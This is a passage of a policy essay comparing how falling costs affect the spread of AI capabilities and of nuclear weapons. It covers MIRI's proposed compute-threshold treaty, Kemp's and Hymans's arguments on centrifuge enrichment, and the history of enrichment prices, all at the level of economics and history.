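A measure is "meek" if the difference between the two developers eventually disappears. Any score with a maximum is meek, because both developers end up close to the maximum. A score without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of *C*. All other measures are "mighty", and on those the large developer keeps or extends its lead.

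The gap between the same two models can shrink by one measure and grow by another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one wrong step ruins it. At first the small developer's model gets 2 percent of steps wrong and the large developer's gets 1 percent wrong. Some years later the figures are 0.2 percent and 0.05 percent, so the gap in error rates has shrunk from 1 percentage point to 0.15. But the longest task each model completes half the time was 34 steps for the small developer's model and 69 for the large developer's, and is now about 350 and 1,390. The gap in task length has therefore grown from 35 steps to about 1,040. Somebody who needs a short job done reliably will soon stop caring which model they use, while somebody with a very long job will keep paying for the better one.

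For misuse, this only partly supports the argument from a lead. Fogelson and colleagues think some dangers arrive mostly when a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through key steps in making a weapon. These are Toner's fixed-capability targets, and limits on computing only delay their spread. Other dangers may keep growing as models improve, because attackers could hit more targets and adapt their attacks better to defenders. A rich defender could keep an edge against attacks of this kind.

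The meek result also gives little information about timing. The gap widens before it narrows, so the window could stay open for a long time. Secrecy at the leading companies would keep it open longer, but small developers eventually catch up on every meek measure as long as some progress in chips and algorithms reaches everybody. The researchers at MIRI want governments to try to stop that progress.

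### Slowing the fall in cost

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proposal in full. The agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to make it safe, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. It would limit training runs, chips and research. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) gives the same numbers as the original draft.

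| Activity | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | A ban |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | A ban |
| Any other training with more than 10^22 operations | Approval in advance, and monitoring |
| Keeping a linked group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | A declared facility that inspectors can visit |

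These limits are low. GPT-4 took more than ten times the computing that the draft would allow, and about 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by 2025. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to reach the ceiling. People could keep using models trained before the agreement, including those above the ceiling.

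Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would take, so the draft makes its computing thresholds easy to change. A technical body would propose new thresholds, overseen by an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. More basic changes would need an amendment accepted by every council member. The countries would also hold a review conference every three years. Since each council member has a veto, either government could keep an outdated threshold in place.

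The limits on research bear most directly on falling cost. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability drops threefold a year, and MIRI says newer data suggest a much faster drop. At the threefold rate, in about two and a half years a single H100 could do what 16 do now. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and say it would be wrong to try.

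A government could instead keep lowering the limit on computing. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency do this as algorithms improve. But lowering the limit works only for a while. If the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a limit of 10^24 would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can do a run of that size in about a week.

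Toner concludes that control will expire, but Scher and colleagues conclude that governments have to restrict the research that makes training cheaper. The draft covers training methods that would sharply reduce the computing a powerful general model needs, more efficient AI chips, new ways of making those chips, and methods for spreading a training run over many scattered computers. It therefore affects both algorithmic efficiency and hardware price-performance.

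People who hold this view think policy can change how fast the cost of AI capabilities falls, while the other arguments in this debate mostly take the fall as given. Suppose restrictions slowed the yearly drop in required computing from threefold to 1.2-fold, a hypothetical figure. One chip would then take about 15 years, instead of two and a half, to be able to replace 16. An agreement with such restrictions would in effect be meant to keep the amount of computing a given capability requires roughly steady, like the amount of fissile material a weapon requires.

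They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself. Another invention like that could undermine the thresholds with little warning, and an approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips from the start.

### Policing research

A new algorithm is an idea, so it needs no building that a satellite could photograph. Researchers could test one in runs below 10^22 operations, which the agreement does not restrict, and share it in conversation. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can at least count and weigh what a plant produces.

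Scher and colleagues reply that few people can do this work, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Inspectors would also restrict training runs above 10^22 operations to approved methods, so anyone using a secret discovery at scale would have to hide the run as well as the research. Past programmes offer some precedent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment it was created, and after the Cold War an international centre offered Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

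The small number of researchers is the strongest part of this reply, but AI may remove that advantage. If AI models learn to do AI research, somebody with a few chips and a capable model could make progress without employing researchers whom an inspector could interview. MIRI concedes that this would make the limits harder to verify. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that companies write a ban on speeding up AI research into the specifications that govern their models' behaviour. That might work for models a company runs itself, but not for an open-weight model whose owner can retrain it to ignore the ban.

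MIRI acknowledges that inspectors probably can't reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s. It also calls the thresholds a gamble that 10^24 operations won't produce a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts, and that 10^22 won't with methods people discover illegally afterwards. If 10^20 operations were enough, no inspectorate could enforce the limit, because one H100 can perform that many in about a day.

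Still, the restrictions can be useful without stopping every discovery. If costs fall half as fast, inspectors have twice as long before the clusters they must find become too small to find. They could also watch the medium-sized runs that remain legal to estimate roughly how much progress is happening despite the restrictions, and adjust the thresholds.

Restricting research could do serious harm to science. Methods that make training cheaper also help universities and small companies, and efficient chips save electricity whatever people use them for. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and want to exempt narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, but they expect the restrictions to be fairly broad within AI. They also admit that governments could abuse a system that tracks researchers. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction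 would justify accepting these harms. Somebody who thinks the chance is far lower, or who mainly fears criminals with better tools, has much less reason to accept them.

People in that last group would get less from the agreement anyway. It freezes the building of new models but leaves existing ones in use, because nobody can recall weights that are already public. Scher and colleagues say a halt has to come before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm just by running, since governments would otherwise have to control the use of models as well as their training. They also say that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, so they propose that the two begin with smaller steps, such as tracking chips domestically and notifying each other of large training runs, while algorithms continue to improve.

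## The view that bomb material became affordable long ago

Toner and the people who want to keep computing under control disagree about AI, but they mostly share the assumption that fissile material has stayed scarce and hard to make. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who once advised the US State Department on nonproliferation, thinks this stopped being true decades ago. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s, a machine for enriching uranium, without foreign help and without materials that export controls could withhold. If he is right, the price of fissile material can't explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons.

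### From K-25 to a school gymnasium

The usual picture of enrichment comes from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its K-25 plant in Tennessee used an older and very expensive method called gaseous diffusion. In a 2025 lecture at MIT, Kemp described K-25 as a single 44-acre building, then the largest in the world, that employed 12,000 workers and used about three times as much electricity as Detroit. It could make material for about 20 weapons a year. Roughly 2,500 centrifuges can now make the same amount in a space the size of a high-school gymnasium. That space is about 25,000 square feet, around 1/77 of K-25's area, and the centrifuges use about as much electricity as an office building of that size.

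A plant for one bomb a year could be smaller still. In a 2014 paper quoted in the blogger Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build one that would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million, about a fifth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

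That figure is easy to misuse. "As little as" marks the low end of a range, and the passage leaves unclear whether the price includes research, raw uranium or failed attempts. The price also covers only the plant that makes the material, so a government would still have to turn the material into a weapon and deliver it.

The gymnasium comparison probably also assumes good modern centrifuges. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges in 2014, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a response to Kemp by Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Yet Kemp's lecture puts Iran's capacity at about one bomb a year. The two figures may come from different years, but that alone doesn't easily explain so wide a gap. A country that can build only simple centrifuges needs many more of them or must accept fewer bombs. Kemp thinks export controls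 still slow the spread of better centrifuges, which is one reason he doesn't want to abolish them.

### How long the machines took to develop

Kemp's case rests mostly on history. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran (MIT News, *3 Questions*, 2014). He concluded that technology had once been a real barrier, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. *Expert* (Nextgov, 2014) reports that he found 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment, and that he thinks many or most developing countries could now do the same.

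In his lecture he put the average development time at about 24 months. This covers only the research needed to get from nothing to a design ready for a plant that only has to be good enough for a bomb. Building the plant takes longer, and so does making it reliable enough to produce reactor fuel for sale.

Kemp's favourite example is Australia, because its programme was the slowest on record. It never employed more than six people, none of whom had worked on enrichment or in any related field before, but they still had a working technology in about six years. Kemp compares the work to writing three or four doctoral dissertations.

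American officials had foreseen this. The National Security Archive (2012), a research institute at George Washington University, published declassified studies from the early 1960s of the risk. The US Atomic Energy Commission had asked one of its contractors, Union Carbide, how long different kinds of country would need to produce highly enriched uranium with centrifuges.

| Type of country | Estimate in 1960 | Estimate in 1964 |
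|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 8 years, or 5 with some knowledge of American work |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years, or 7 with knowledge of American work |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | 9 years, with foreign advisers, knowledge of American work and imported equipment |

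The company lengthened its estimates after trying the work itself. By Kemp's account, a Union Carbide team of at most 15 people learned to make all the parts and ran a group of linked centrifuges within 15 months. But the team had the advantage of a Soviet design that an Austrian scientist had brought to the United States. The estimates are also much longer than Kemp's 24 months because they cover the time until a country has produced the material.

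The bottom row describes the non-industrial countries of 1964, so it need not contradict Kemp's claim that nearly all states could manage without foreign help. Kemp argues that the simple centrifuge has changed little since then, while ordinary engineering has improved almost everywhere. Even in 1960, one commission official thought that 20 to 30 countries besides the leaders had the necessary skills.

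### Programmes that stayed hidden

A small building that uses little electricity doesn't look unusual from outside. Kemp's lecture lists how long several centrifuge programmes ran before American intelligence knew of them.

| Country | Time before the United States knew |
|---|---|
| Iran | about 6 years |
| Libya | 16 years |
| China | about 21 years |
| North Korea | 26 years |
| Soviet Union | 34 years after its first plant |

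North Korea's programme became known only because the government itself revealed it during diplomatic talks. The Soviet case is the most surprising, because the United States watched no country more closely. Individual analysts had suspected that the Soviets used centrifuges, but their colleagues couldn't believe that the Soviets had moved on from the American method.

These times are much longer than the two years that development took on average, so a government might finish before anyone noticed. But not all of them show that a serious effort can stay secret. Libya's programme was hard to find partly because it involved so little activity. American intelligence discovered the Iranian and Libyan programmes by watching people, including some who worked for Pakistan. Kemp himself says that secrets tend to leak eventually, often through tapped phones, and that intelligence agencies are confident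 they know which countries have the bomb.

The evidence on secrecy matters for AI because control gets harder as the thing inspectors are looking for gets smaller, as Toner illustrates with an imagined case. Uranium enrichment plants have actually shrunk in this way, from 44 acres to the size of a gymnasium.

### Why capable countries stopped short

New weapons programmes became less frequent anyway. Kemp counts about 25 since 1940, or one every three years, but only about one every six years since 1990. Several countries that developed centrifuges on their own, including Italy and Sweden, never built nuclear weapons.

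He told MIT News that most countries capable of building a bomb seem satisfied with having the option. Unless a country faces a serious threat, good relations with the United States and its trading partners matter more to it than a bomb. Many governments also see giving up nuclear weapons as part of behaving responsibly, and nearly all have promised to do so in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970.

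Jenkins gives the treaty more of the credit. In 2014 only Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and the newly independent South Sudan were outside it. He knew of only nine members that had done, or might have done, secret nuclear work after joining. All but Iraq and Syria had given it up, by choice or under pressure, well before they had a weapon. He thinks members see a shared benefit in avoiding an arms race with their neighbours, and may also fear an attack before they finish a weapon.

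The simplest comparison between uranium and AI overstates the role of price. If enrichment became affordable in the 1970s and 1980s and few states built bombs afterwards, politics must be much of the reason. Governments might likewise restrain the use of an AI capability even after many countries can afford to train models that have it.

But political restraint has been expensive. In his lecture, Kemp very roughly estimated that sanctions on Iran since 1995 had cost $360 billion and that the Iraq War had cost the United States $1.7 trillion. Restraint also has to be maintained constantly. The United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium when it bought nuclear reactors, but it may drop the promise if another country in the region gets permission to enrich. In 2025 the United States was negotiating an agreement with Saudi Arabia that, according to leaks, had no such restriction.

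Nor can politics be separated from technology as neatly as the argument suggests. Kemp says in the lecture that the decision to seek a bomb is political but depends closely on the technology a country already has. Leaving out the four countries that had weapons before civilian nuclear power existed, he finds that about 80 percent of weapons programmes drew on civilian technology, people or facilities. With about 25 weapons programmes and 32 countries with nuclear power, he estimates the chance that a country with nuclear power will also pursue weapons, or at least the ability to make them:

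0.80 × 25 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.62

Kemp thinks many countries buy reactors because they already want the option of a weapon, so the 62 percent figure doesn't show how often nuclear power makes a country want a bomb. Having reactors probably also increases interest in weapons. If having the technology does make a government more likely to use it for a weapon, cheaper technology adds to the political work of preventing weapons programs, even when it doesn't determine whether a country builds a bomb.

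### Badly managed programmes

In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, published a year before Kemp's paper, the political scientist Jacques Hymans challenged a cruder claim by George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, that anyone with a hundred million dollars could become a nuclear power. Hymans replied that if technical difficulty were the main obstacle, early projects should have been slow and often failed, and later ones should have gone faster.

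Later bomb projects took longer and failed more often than early ones. Hymans counts 17 projects in which a country's leaders were clearly committed to building a bomb. (Kemp's total is higher because he includes countries that wanted only the option of building one.) The first seven all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the next ten had succeeded by 2013, and those took about 17 years.

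Lack of money doesn't explain the failures. Over nearly a decade, Iraq spent about a billion dollars, 50 times Kemp's figure for a small plant, and produced no highly enriched uranium. On average, the countries that failed had a higher income per person when they started than the countries that succeeded.

Hymans blames management. Most early projects were in countries whose institutions protected scientists from political interference, while many later ones were in countries where a powerful ruler could overrule them. The more such a ruler wants the bomb, the more he tends to meddle. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's government wore down its scientists with distrust and came to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers. China succeeded under Mao because the general in charge, Nie Rongzhen, put expertise ahead of political loyalty. China tested its first bomb nine years after starting, shortly before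 the Cultural Revolution sent many of its scientists to work on farms.

Hymans's book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, on which this essay is based, adds case studies of Yugoslavia and Argentina. Hibbs (2013), reviewing the book in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, agrees that how leaders organise and manage a programme will probably determine whether it succeeds.

Kemp and Hymans disagree less than it seems. Kemp told MIT News that running a research programme is still the hard part, and that Libya and possibly Iraq were held back by their own institutions. He thinks export controls can make such weaknesses worse, which is another reason to keep the controls. The two men also measure different things, since Kemp's 24 months end with a working centrifuge design and Hymans's 17 years end with a bomb.

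Seventeen cases are also too few to support a precise rule, and they are not a fair sample of what countries can do. Sweden and Japan could probably have built a bomb more easily than Libya, but they are not on Hymans's list because they never committed to building one. The later projects therefore came mostly from governments that wanted a bomb badly enough to defy everyone else, and such governments are often poor managers. Price and politics may both have played a part, with politics discouraging competent governments and technical difficulty stopping many of the others.

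Even competent countries can struggle to get from a machine to a reliable plant. Kemp says in his lecture that Japan built a large enrichment capacity but that almost all of it later broke because its engineers kept repeating a mistake. He puts Brazil in the same group. These failures matter more for a country that needs fuel every year than for one that wants material for a few bombs, so they limit his claim but don't refute it.

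Other enrichment projects have cost far more. The United States spent more than $2 billion over 27 years on laser enrichment before a private company dropped the effort in 1999, according to James Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. That project used a different technology and had commercial aims, so it is weak evidence about the cost of simple centrifuges, but it is a reason not to judge the cost of enrichment only by the cheapest success.

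### Stolen plans that slowed their buyers

Foreign help can even slow a programme. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole centrifuge plans from a European company, and he later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, uses Kemp's figures to argue that the theft helped less than people think. Pakistan took six years to complete a centrifuge from the stolen plans, while countries that developed a simple one themselves took two years on average.

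The plans were incomplete, and the company had already abandoned the design. They also lacked tacit knowledge, which engineers gain by doing the work and can't fully write down. Libya and Iran inherited the same problems. Because Khan's customers used the same parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for. American and British agencies had penetrated the network by 2000, and in 2003 they tracked parts from the factory to a ship bound for Libya.

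Montgomery calls the overall effect of the spread of centrifuges a nonproliferation success, which seems generous. Pakistan got the bomb, and North Korea chose a better design than Libya and Iran had and learned to make the parts itself. North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's network didn't hasten it much, but centrifuges have probably enlarged the country's stockpile since. Montgomery is more convincing about why governments can fail for decades to take a cheap route. They may want the bomb too little, manage the work badly, or buy a complicated design when a simpler one would do.

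He also expects newer technologies, including AI, to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. This prediction is about AI as a tool for nuclear programmes and is no reason to think that AI itself will spread slowly.

Tacit knowledge probably protects AI training to some extent, since a team with enough chips still has to know how to use them. It offers much less protection once somebody has the weights, because a stolen model already works, whereas Khan's customers still had to build the machines from his plans.

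### A state and a small group

Kemp's claim is about states. A plant that costs $20 million would be a small item in most national budgets, and a government can give its engineers a building, a cover story and years to work. A terrorist group needs the same things but has to get them on territory someone else controls.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, told Canadian legislators that making highly enriched uranium or plutonium is probably beyond any plausible terrorist group, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. He was more worried about a group that got hold of finished material. Hymans argues that if so many governments have failed even with a billion dollars or a decade of work, claims that terrorists could easily succeed deserve scepticism.

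The Australian team of six makes the barrier look lower than this, but they worked for a government and needed about six years just to develop the technology. Enrichment became much cheaper, then more or less settled at a scale that suits a state. Kemp says the technology needed for nuclear weapons has "remained static" and that countries have caught up with it. Enrichment plants never shrank enough to fit in a garage, so nonproliferation has not been tested under those conditions.

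AI could reach that point, since the computing needed for a fixed capability keeps falling. Kemp and Jenkins's reasons for restraint also apply poorly to private misuse. A government that builds a bomb risks its trade and security ties with other countries. A person running a copied model at home has signed no treaty, and other governments can't threaten him with sanctions. Kemp's history therefore supports some optimism about agreements between governments over large AI projects, but very little about keeping a cheap, dangerous model away from criminals.

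## What fissile material has cost since 1945

Kemp's $20 million plant is hard to reconcile with the common belief that bomb material has always been expensive. Part of the difficulty is that "the cost of fissile material" can mean what the first producers spent, what customers pay for a unit of enrichment, or what a government must spend to make its own material without anyone's permission. After inflation, the price of enrichment has roughly halved since 1971. The minimum a country must spend to get its own supply has fallen much further, but mostly in a single step.

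### The first plants

The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington. Of this, $1.19 billion went to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, and $390 million went to Hanford, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, cost only $74 million, or about 4 percent of the total.

In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) calculates that plants for making fissile material accounted for roughly four-fifths of the project's spending, which totaled about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. In his view the bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one, which helps explain why Germany never came close to building one. German scientists understood much of the physics, but the country never reached industrial production.

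Brookings also divides the wartime spending by the four bombs and test devices the project produced, which gives $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. That average is a poor guide to what a bomb costs, because nearly three-quarters of the money went on construction and other one-off expenses, and the plants could keep producing after the war.

The United States was also paying for several methods at once. An electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge cost $478 million, almost as much as the $512 million for K-25, and a smaller plant used another method. The country abandoned both methods after the war because they cost too much, according to the United Nations' *Effects of the possible use of nuclear weapons* (1968), a study by twelve experts from both sides of the Cold War. Those two plants had used about a quarter of the project's money, and later countries could skip them.

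### The price of enrichment from 1971 to 2025

In 1969 the US government began enriching uranium for the private owners of nuclear power stations, and official documents record what it charged. From February 1971 the charge was $28.70 per kilogram unit, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Legal Validity of the Charge of $28.70 per Kilogram Unit*. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recorded a rise to $53.35 and examined a proposal to charge $76 (GAO 1975). By September 1979 the price was about $89, according to GAO's *Cost To Retire Uranium Enrichment Facilities Should Be Included* (1979). In 1984 the Department of Energy offered customers a contract with a ceiling of $135, which GAO examined in *Information on DOE's Costing and Pricing of Uranium Enrichment Services* (1984). The average for 2025 comes from the U.S. Energy Information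 Administration.

American consumer prices rose about eightfold between 1971 and 2025. The table uses that consumer price index to convert each figure.

| Year | Price per SWU at the time | In 2025 dollars (rounded) | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $28.70 | $230 | Government charge |
| 1975 | $53.35 | $320 | Government charge |
| 1975 | $76 | $450 | Proposed government charge |
| 1979 | about $89 | $390 | Government charge |
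| 1984 | $135 | $420 | Ceiling in a government contract |
| 2025 | $108.70 | $109 | Average paid by US reactor operators |

Adjusted for inflation, the price rose by nearly 5 percent a year until 1984 and then fell by a little over 3 percent a year. Over the full 54 years it fell by about 1.4 percent a year, a rate at which a price halves in about fifty years.

The early figures need care because they are prices a government chose. In 1971 much of the enrichment plant stood idle because power stations needed far less enrichment than the armed forces once had, and the Atomic Energy Commission left depreciation and interest on the idle part out of its civilian charge. In 1975 the charge still covered no taxes, insurance or return for shareholders, and it based depreciation on construction costs from 20 to 30 years earlier. The proposal for $76 would have added taxes and insurance, but the figure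 depended heavily on judgement. The same calculation gave $61 with a discount rate of 6.5 percent and $81 with 14 percent. Companies that hoped to build their own plants expected to charge about $100 at first.

The 1984 ceiling owed even more to accounting. The Department of Energy had calculated that its costs over the next ten years would be $161.91 per unit, while foreign suppliers were reportedly selling at $100 to $117. It then stopped counting 60 percent of the depreciation on its half-idle plants, which took off about $10. It also valued its stock of natural uranium at the $9 a pound it had paid rather than the market price of about $40, which took off another $17 and brought the ceiling to $135.

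GAO also calculated the government's full cost per unit. In fiscal year 1971 it was $34.01, while the average selling price was $26.71. By 1983 the cost had risen to $181.79 and the average price to $143.90.

A different starting point changes the long-run trend, but not by much. The price fell by 1.7 percent a year when measured from the full cost in 1971 (about $270 in 2025 dollars), and by 3.4 percent a year when measured from the $100 that private companies expected to charge in 1975 (about $600 in 2025 dollars). Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, it falls by a larger factor in two years than the price of enrichment did in fifty, even when measured from the higher 1975 price.

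Electricity was a large factor in both the rise and the later fall. All three American plants still used gaseous diffusion, and electricity made up $52 of the $161.91 that the department calculated in 1984. Interest on the government's investment made up another $57. Centrifuges, which need much less electricity, have since taken over the market. Acton points out that the most expensive supplier sets the market price, so customers would have got the full benefit only once the diffusion plants stopped competing.

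Prices have recently gone up again for political reasons. Data Center Dynamics, citing the Financial Times, put the price of a unit at $190 in 2025, up from $56 three years earlier, and blamed American sanctions and a Russian export ban as well as new demand. World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels* says spot prices, which are for immediate delivery, were still rising when Urenco, a European enrichment company, published its 2025 results. The average price American operators paid was much lower, probably because many of them buy under contracts signed years earlier. After inflation, $190 is only about 17 percent less than the government charged in 1971, so customers without a contract have lost most of the saving from half a century of better machines.

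### Twenty-five kilograms at civilian prices

The United Nations study assumed that one simple warhead needs 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a similar amount as its threshold for no longer being able to rule out a bomb, though some experts think that figure is too high.

Enriching 25 kilograms to weapon grade takes roughly 4,800 SWU. The study's own cost figures imply somewhat more than 5,000, because the number depends on how much natural uranium the plant uses. At the 2025 average price,

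4,800 × $108.70 ≈ $520,000

The natural uranium would add about $800,000 at that year's average price, bringing the total to about $1.3 million.

In 1968, adjusted for inflation, the same material cost about twice as much as in 2025. The study put weapon-grade uranium from the American plants at $11,000 to $12,000 a kilogram, so 25 kilograms cost $275,000 to $300,000, or $2.7 million to $2.9 million in 2025 dollars. A bomb's worth of uranium has therefore been cheap relative to a national budget for as long as there has been a civilian price from which to calculate its cost.

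But no country that wants a bomb can buy at this price. Commercial plants sell enrichment for reactor fuel, and suppliers do not offer weapon-grade uranium for weapons. A country with its own civilian plant could try to divert some of the output, but IAEA inspectors compare the uranium that enters a plant with the product and waste that come out. Acton explains that this comparison gives them only statistical confidence, because all measurements have errors. It still makes diversion risky, because a government might be caught before it has a weapon.

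Suppliers also guard their centrifuge designs. Even the United States and France bought the Urenco centrifuges in their enrichment plants on "black box" terms, which keep the design secret from the operator. Only 14 countries had enrichment plants when Acton wrote, about 2016. The lasting expense is therefore an enrichment capacity that suppliers cannot cut off and inspectors do not see.

The 1968 study gives a rough idea of how much that independence used to add to the cost. The experts estimated that a centrifuge plant making 50 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year would cost $130 million, and that the uranium would cost about $500,000 a kilogram. That is more than 40 times the price of material from the huge American plants. A small producer would have paid $12.5 million for the 25 kilograms that cost the United States less than $300,000.

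### A country's own programme

Most of the study's estimates concern plutonium, which the experts thought was cheaper for a country that wanted only a few warheads a year. They priced two ten-year programmes.

| Cost over ten years, in dollars of the time | One warhead a year | Ten warheads a year |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | $70 million | $151 million |
| Design and manufacture | $18 million | $18 million |
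| Testing | $12 million | $15 million |
| Storage and maintenance | $4 million | $4 million |
| Total | $104 million | $188 million |

In 2025 dollars, the totals are about $1.0 billion and $1.8 billion. The larger programme makes ten times as many warheads for less than twice the money, so each one costs $1.9 million instead of over $10 million. Most of the expense is in getting started. Plutonium production resembles training an AI model in this respect, since both need a large investment before the first result and much less for each one after it, although each new warhead still needs its own plutonium.

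The experts based these figures on countries that already had nuclear reactors and advanced industry, and warned that others would pay considerably more. They thought producing warheads continuously would take about 1,300 engineers and 500 scientists. These 1,800 people would have to build and run everything from the plants to the finished weapon, a much larger job than that of Australia's six-person centrifuge team, which was developing one machine.

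A country with a large civilian power reactor could use part of it to make plutonium, which would cut the yearly cost of the smaller programme from $11 million to about $6 million. The experts also expected the world's power reactors to produce enough plutonium for thousands of bombs a year by 1980. They said the cost of developing simple warheads was already falling because more of the technology was becoming public and newcomers could avoid earlier programmes' mistakes.

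Fissile material was never most of the cost of a serious nuclear force, because bombers and missiles cost much more than warheads. A "modest" force with 100 warheads would cost at least $1.7 billion over the ten years, and the plutonium would be less than a tenth of that. The experts concluded that, apart from the five countries that already had the bomb, only about seven could pay for even this force without diverting a major part of their technical resources. Real forces cost more. France spent about $8.4 billion on its military nuclear programme up to 1969, and Britain spent a similar amount.

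Governments rarely publish what secret programmes cost, so good figures for later ones are scarce. The French accounts in the study, which are among the most useful, show that France spent $880 million on producing fissile material from 1960 to 1964, while it was building its own diffusion plant. That is roughly $9 billion in 2025 dollars, about as much as K-25 had cost. An advanced industrial country therefore saved little by using the same method fifteen years later.

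Estimates of the cost of centrifuge enrichment vary enormously. Acton thinks a country would probably spend at least a few hundred million dollars to enrich uranium on a meaningful scale, even if it started from stolen designs. Kemp estimates that a plant producing enough material for one bomb a year could cost "as little as" $20 million, or about $27 million in 2025 dollars. The 1968 plant, which could produce enough for two bombs a year, would cost about $1.25 billion in 2025 dollars.

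These estimates measure different things. Acton includes the cost of developing the technology, which Kemp's figure may leave out, and an effort like Iran's is bigger than one bomb a year requires. The experts of 1968 said they lacked reliable data, because most governments kept centrifuge research secret, and they took their estimate from a 1960 American report on a very early machine. Acton's figure is probably closer than Kemp's to what a government should expect to spend, though Iraq's failed billion-dollar effort shows that even a large budget may not be enough.

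### The one large fall

The centrifuge has cut the cost of enrichment capacity about twentyfold. K-25 cost $512 million to the end of 1945, or between $9 billion and $12 billion in 2025 dollars, depending on how one adjusts for inflation. That is between $460 million and $600 million for each bomb's worth of yearly output, using Kemp's figure of about 20 bombs a year. Kemp's small centrifuge plant costs about $27 million for the same output.

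This is only a rough measure. K-25 was the first plant of its kind, built in a hurry during a war. The United Nations study estimates that the first American diffusion plant cost about $1 billion in all, which suggests that the government kept spending on it after 1945. If the figure of 20 bombs a year reflects that later work, the true fall in cost per bomb is larger. If a few hundred million dollars is a more realistic price for a small centrifuge programme, the fall could be much smaller, or there may have been hardly any.

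The fall in the minimum cost of an enrichment plant is easier to establish. Diffusion required an enormous plant, however few bombs a country wanted. The 1968 study estimated the cost of a plant of economic size at $750 million to $1 billion, or about $7 billion to $10 billion in 2025 dollars. A centrifuge plant can be small, and even at $300 million it costs less than a twentieth as much. At Kemp's price, it costs less than a two-hundredth as much. This would matter little to the United States, which wanted thousands of warheads, but a great deal to a poorer country that wanted only a few.

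A country's own supply of fissile material became far cheaper when centrifuges replaced diffusion, but its cost did not keep falling at anything like that pace afterward.

### Whether lasers could bring another

For decades, the most likely source of another large fall in cost has been laser enrichment, which uses lasers to separate uranium isotopes. In 1984 the Department of Energy was developing a laser process and an advanced centrifuge, and hoped that one of them would cut costs substantially and be producing enriched uranium by the early 1990s. The American laser effort ended in 1999 without meeting that goal.

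Another process, developed by the Australian company Silex Systems, has had a similarly slow history. According to Acton, Silex's American partner decided in 2003 that the process was too expensive to commercialise. General Electric acquired the rights in 2006, and American regulators licensed a commercial plant in 2012. More than three years later, General Electric's joint venture with Hitachi had still not decided whether to build it.

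There is little sign in the 2026 market that lasers have made enrichment cheaper. Prices have risen steeply, and Urenco, which uses centrifuges, is adding 2.5 million SWU of capacity, according to World Nuclear News. For comparison, American reactor operators bought about 13 million SWU in 2025. If lasers prove cheaper, their owners may keep most of the saving, because the most expensive supplier would still set the price. Few consumers would notice a lower price anyway, since enrichment is at most about 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity.

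The effect on weapons could be larger. General Electric's joint venture advertised that a Silex plant would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy, and Acton asks whether a secret one would therefore be harder to find. A profitable plant might also encourage other governments to develop lasers for themselves. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the process would make weapon-grade uranium, because important details are secret. The regulators who licensed the plant did not try to judge the wider risk. The company produced the only known assessment by people with detailed knowledge of the process, which was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

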